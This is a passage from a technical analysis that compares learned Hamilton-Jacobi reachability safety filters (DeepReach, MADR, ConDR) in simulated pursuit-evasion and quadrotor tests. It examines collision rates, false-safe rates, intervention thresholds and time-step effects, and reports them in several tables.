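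They used two adversaries. The pure-pursuit adversary always turns towards the evader at its maximum rate. The learned adversary plays the worst-case disturbance according to one fixed DeepReach network, which is the same for all methods. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision and, in brackets, the percentage of time steps on which the filter intervened:

| Filter | Air3D, pursuit | Air3D, learned | Air6D, pursuit | Air6D, learned |
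|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 21.5 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepReach | 4.6 ± 0.5 (5.4) | 4.0 ± 4.2 (7.4) | 3.4 ± 0.8 (3.8) | 9.8 ± 0.8 (6.0) |
| MADR | 9.0 ± 1.7 (5.3) | 17.2 ± 1.0 (7.3) | 4.8 ± 0.6 (3.7) | 11.3 ± 1.5 (6.0) |
| ConDR | 0.0 ± 0.0 (5.5) | 0.4 ± 0.5 (6.9) | 2.1 ± 0.5 (3.7) | 7.8 ± 1.0 (6.2) |
| ConDR-MADR | 7.7 ± 0.2 (5.8) | 15.3 ± 1.8 (7.3) | 4.3 ± 0.0 (3.8) | 11.8 ± 0.6 (5.9) |

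Since every start is savable, a perfect filter would have no collisions in any column, apart from the effects of simulating in discrete steps. MADR does worst on Air3D, where it prevents only a fifth of the collisions with the learned adversary. Its network there has a higher overlap with the true unsafe set than DeepReach's, but also a much higher false-safe rate. The false-safe rate predicted collisions better than the overlap did.

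The filters intervened about equally often in each column, but ConDR, whose training pushes the learned value down, had fewer collisions than DeepReach. The difference in collisions must come from when the filters intervened or how they then steered.

DeepReach's result against the learned adversary on Air3D has a standard deviation larger than its mean, so some of its five networks must have done about as well as ConDR and at least one must have done much worse.

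### Raising the intervention threshold

A higher threshold makes a filter intervene earlier, so it should prevent collisions caused by late intervention. Givens and colleagues raised the threshold c in steps for all the networks, again from safe starts. On Air3D, DeepReach and MADR had no collisions once c reached 0.03. At that threshold, they intervened 60% to 80% more often than ConDR did at c = 0, where ConDR already had no collisions.

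This suggests that late intervention was the main cause of their collisions on Air3D, though a higher threshold also gives the evader more room to recover from a brief wrong turn. The result rules out a controller that keeps steering the wrong way, like the one that trapped the braking car on a ripple, because no threshold would help in that case.

The inference is stronger for MADR than for DeepReach. MADR has many false-safe states on Air3D, so many trajectories could cross the boundary undetected. DeepReach has few, and its learned unsafe set is larger than the true one. Late intervention could still explain DeepReach's collisions if the false-safe layer is thin but covers much of the boundary. Small steering errors soon after the handover could also explain them.

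The variants of ConDR that Givens and colleagues trained on Air3D also show that the false-safe rate does not determine the collision rate. The rates for DeepReach and ConDR match the pure-pursuit results above, so this test presumably used the same adversary:

| Training variant | False-safe rate (%) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 0.22 | 4.6 ± 0.5 |
| DeepReach with V_θ held below l | 0.14 | 1.9 ± 0.6 |
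| The same, with only the first loss term and ε = 0 | 0.00 | 34.8 ± 2.4 |
| First two loss terms, ε = 0 | 0.02 | 2.2 ± 0.5 |
| All three loss terms, ε = 0 | 0.21 | 1.3 ± 0.5 |
| First two loss terms, ε = 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.4 ± 0.3 |
| ConDR without the second loss term | 0.06 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| ConDR without holding V_θ below l | 1.07 | 9.0 ± 1.9 |
| ConDR | 0.09 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The variant with the highest collision rate has no false-safe states, because it labels every state unsafe. The filter is therefore on from the first step and cannot intervene late, so the collisions can only come from wrong commands. Its induced controller collided from 34.8% of the safe starts, about twice the rate of an evader that flies straight.

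The false-safe rate and the collision rate also diverge in less extreme cases. DeepReach and the variant with all three loss terms and ε = 0 have almost the same false-safe rate, but DeepReach has more than three times as many collisions. Even the one ConDR network with false-safe states had no collisions, apparently because the vehicles never passed through those states.

### Air6D and the controller

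On Air6D, ConDR labels only 0.06% of unsafe states as safe, so its filter should almost always take over while escape is still possible. Yet 7.8% of the runs that started from safe states ended in a collision with the learned adversary, about half the rate without a filter.

The most likely explanation is that the evader can still escape at the handover but then collides because the network's gradient gives the wrong turn. This is also an inference, since Givens and colleagues did not record the true value at each handover, which would show whether escape was still possible. Letting the grid solution steer from ConDR's boundary onwards would be another direct test. For the sweep on Air6D, they report that ConDR had the fewest collisions at every threshold, but they do not report that any threshold eliminated collisions.

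The wrong commands may also come from states outside the training box. On Air3D, the state contains only the relative position, so vehicles that leave the box are far apart. But the Air6D state contains both positions on a map, so two vehicles can fly off the map side by side. At 0.75 m/s, vehicles that start near the edge soon leave the map, and the network then has to extrapolate while the evader needs a good command.

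### Rollout length, time step and adversary

If a simulated run lasts longer than the value function's horizon, the machine can fail after the horizon from a start that was correctly labelled safe. This cannot explain the collisions on Air3D and Air6D. The true unsafe set of this game stops growing within the one-second horizon, so a start that is safe for that long is safe forever. A longer run can still affect the collision rates, because it gives a flawed controller more chances to fail where a collision was avoidable.

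The time step is harder to rule out. If the filter checks the value every Δt seconds, the evader may fly straight for up to Δt seconds after it should have turned. It can still make the ideal turns Δt seconds late. At 0.75 m/s, this keeps it within 2 × 0.75 × Δt = 1.5Δt metres of the ideal path, so the delay reduces clearance by at most that distance. The limit is 3 cm for a step of 0.02 seconds and 0.75 cm for a step of 0.005 seconds.

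A threshold of 0.03 is just enough to cover a loss of 3 cm. With steps of 0.02 seconds, even a filter with the exact value function could intervene too late at c = 0, and raising c to 0.03 would fix this. The Air3D sweep shows that the interventions came too late, but part of the delay could come from the simulation rather than the network. ConDR had no collisions at c = 0, but this doesn't rule out a delay from the simulation, because ConDR's boundary lies on average about 1 cm outside the true one, which makes up for some delay.

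The time step is a poor explanation for ConDR's collisions on Air6D. Air3D and Air6D have the same game and speeds, and in both, ConDR's learned unsafe set exceeds the true one by about 0.6% of the box's volume. If both simulations used the same step, a delay large enough to cause collisions in 7.8% of runs on Air6D should have caused them in far more than 0.4% of runs on Air3D.

In the chase simulated by Teoh and colleagues, the pursuer caught the evader in 10 of the 100 runs even when the grid solution steered both vehicles. These losses must come from the grid's errors and the simulation, since no network was involved. About 10 of DeepReach's 71 losses in the same test may therefore not be due to the network. A filter is especially prone to such losses because it acts only when the value is near zero.

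A collision from a safe start counts against the filter however strong the adversary is, since the evader should be able to escape any pursuer within the limits. But a weak adversary can make a filter look better than it is. In tests by Teoh and colleagues, the grid solution's pursuer caught MADR's evader in 17 of 100 runs, while DeepReach's pursuer caught it in only 1. That DeepReach network was poor, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference. Still, the learned adversary of Givens and colleagues also comes from a DeepReach network, so an optimal pursuer might well cause more collisions than their table shows.

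Results from *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* suggest the same. In the paper's version of Air3D, each network steered both vehicles, and the evader survived for 91.8% to 92.3% of starting states, depending on the method. The true safe set fills only 91.4% of the box used in the tests by Givens and colleagues. If the boxes are the same, some evaders escaped from states where an optimal pursuer would have caught them. The simulation could also have missed collisions between time steps, which would account for part of the difference.

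### Larger systems and a faster pursuer

Givens and colleagues ran a second set of tests from starts at some distance from the failure set, without checking that escape was possible. Some of these starts may be doomed, so even a perfect filter might not reach zero. The two larger systems have no adversary:

| Filter | Three vehicles (9 variables): collisions (%) | Steps with intervention (%) | Quadrotor (13 variables): collisions (%) | Steps with intervention (%) |
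|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | – | 8.5 | – |
| DeepReach | 12.6 ± 0.5 | 5.2 | 8.1 ± 0.3 | 0.6 |
| MADR | 12.2 ± 0.3 | 5.2 | 7.9 ± 0.1 | 1.2 |
| ConDR | 4.2 ± 0.3 | 5.2 | 5.2 ± 0.7 | 1.4 |
| ConDR-MADR | 7.3 ± 1.2 | 5.3 | 7.9 ± 0.1 | 1.3 |

With three vehicles, DeepReach prevented fewer than a fifth of the collisions and ConDR prevented almost three quarters, though both intervened equally often. So for at least 8.4% of the starts, a filter could have prevented the collision but DeepReach's did not. There is no grid solution to compare against, so it is unclear whether DeepReach's filter intervened too late or steered badly.

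On the quadrotor, DeepReach intervened on less than half as many steps as ConDR, which is consistent with its boundary being too optimistic. But MADR intervened almost as often as ConDR and did hardly better than DeepReach, so too few interventions cannot fully explain the results.

In another experiment on Air3D and Air6D, Givens and colleagues deliberately created an optimistic boundary by making the pursuer faster by a fraction M and the evader slower by the same fraction, while the filter still assumed equal speeds. A faster pursuer enlarges the true unsafe set, so a previously correct boundary is now too close to the pursuer. Collision rates for networks trained with a safety margin ε held steady until M was roughly equal to ε, then rose. A ConDR network trained with ε = 0 failed almost as early as DeepReach. The margin thus protected against a slightly wrong boundary, but overlap with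 the true unsafe set fell roughly in proportion to ε.
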